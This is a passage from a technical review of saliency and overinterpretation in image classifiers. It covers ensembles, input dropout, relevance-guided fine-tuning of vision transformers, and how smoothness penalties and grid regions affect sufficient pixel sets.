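Carter and colleagues tried two ways to reduce overinterpretation. The first was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks was 96.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, about a percentage point better than a single network. Its sufficient sets were also larger than those of its members, probably because a few pixels that suffice for one network rarely suffice for the other four.

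The second, input dropout, sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. It also produced larger sets. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary test images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with added noise, blur and other distortions.

Carter and colleagues treat larger sets as a sign of less overinterpretation because people recognised images better when more pixels were visible. But almost any extra pixels would probably help people recognise an image, so this does not show that the ones in the larger sets are meaningful. The accuracy gains from dropout did not extend to new undistorted photographs. On CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of similar images, dropout lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 88.9% to 86.3% and VGG16's from 86.2% to 81.0%. Dropout may mainly make a network better at tolerating damaged pixels. The ensemble's accuracy did improve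 on these photographs, to 90.3%.

Chefer and colleagues tried to change more directly what the network relies on. They fine-tuned vision transformers on 1,500 photographs with outlines of the main object, using a loss that rewards relevance scores inside the outline and penalises those outside it. Another term in the loss preserved the network's original predictions. Average accuracy fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet but rose by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. The rise on ObjectNet is better evidence of a real change than the improved relevance maps, because the training rewarded those maps directly.

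### What smoothness and regions gain and lose

Many methods require smooth masks or select whole regions to make the results easier to read. Carter and colleagues object that these constraints can mislead. If a classifier uses scattered pixels, a method that can only return neat shapes will make the classifier look more sensible than it is.

In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, a smoothness penalty improved soundness by making it harder to find a mask that supported a wrong label. This is a reason to want smoothness regardless of how the masks look. The "frog" mask was already produced with such a penalty, though, so smoothness reduces the problem without eliminating it.

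The smoothness penalty can also lower the retained score. For one photograph of a desk, the network's confidence in "desk" was 0.67 on the full image. The mask's insertion area was 0.70 with a light penalty and 0.65 with one ten times as strong. The loss is small and the stronger penalty makes the map easier to read, but one photograph is not enough to tell how large the loss usually is.

Regions also make the sets larger, and some of the extra area may be irrelevant to the classifier. With Shitole and colleagues' 7×7 grid, 80% of the ImageNet photographs had a sufficient set of at most ten squares, about a fifth of the image. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, each square contains 1,024 pixels. Suppose a classifier depends on five pixels in five different squares, perhaps because of a faint mark left by one camera. The smallest sufficient set of squares then contains 5,120 pixels, only five of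 which matter. If those squares cover a dog's face, a reader will probably conclude that the classifier recognises dogs by their faces.
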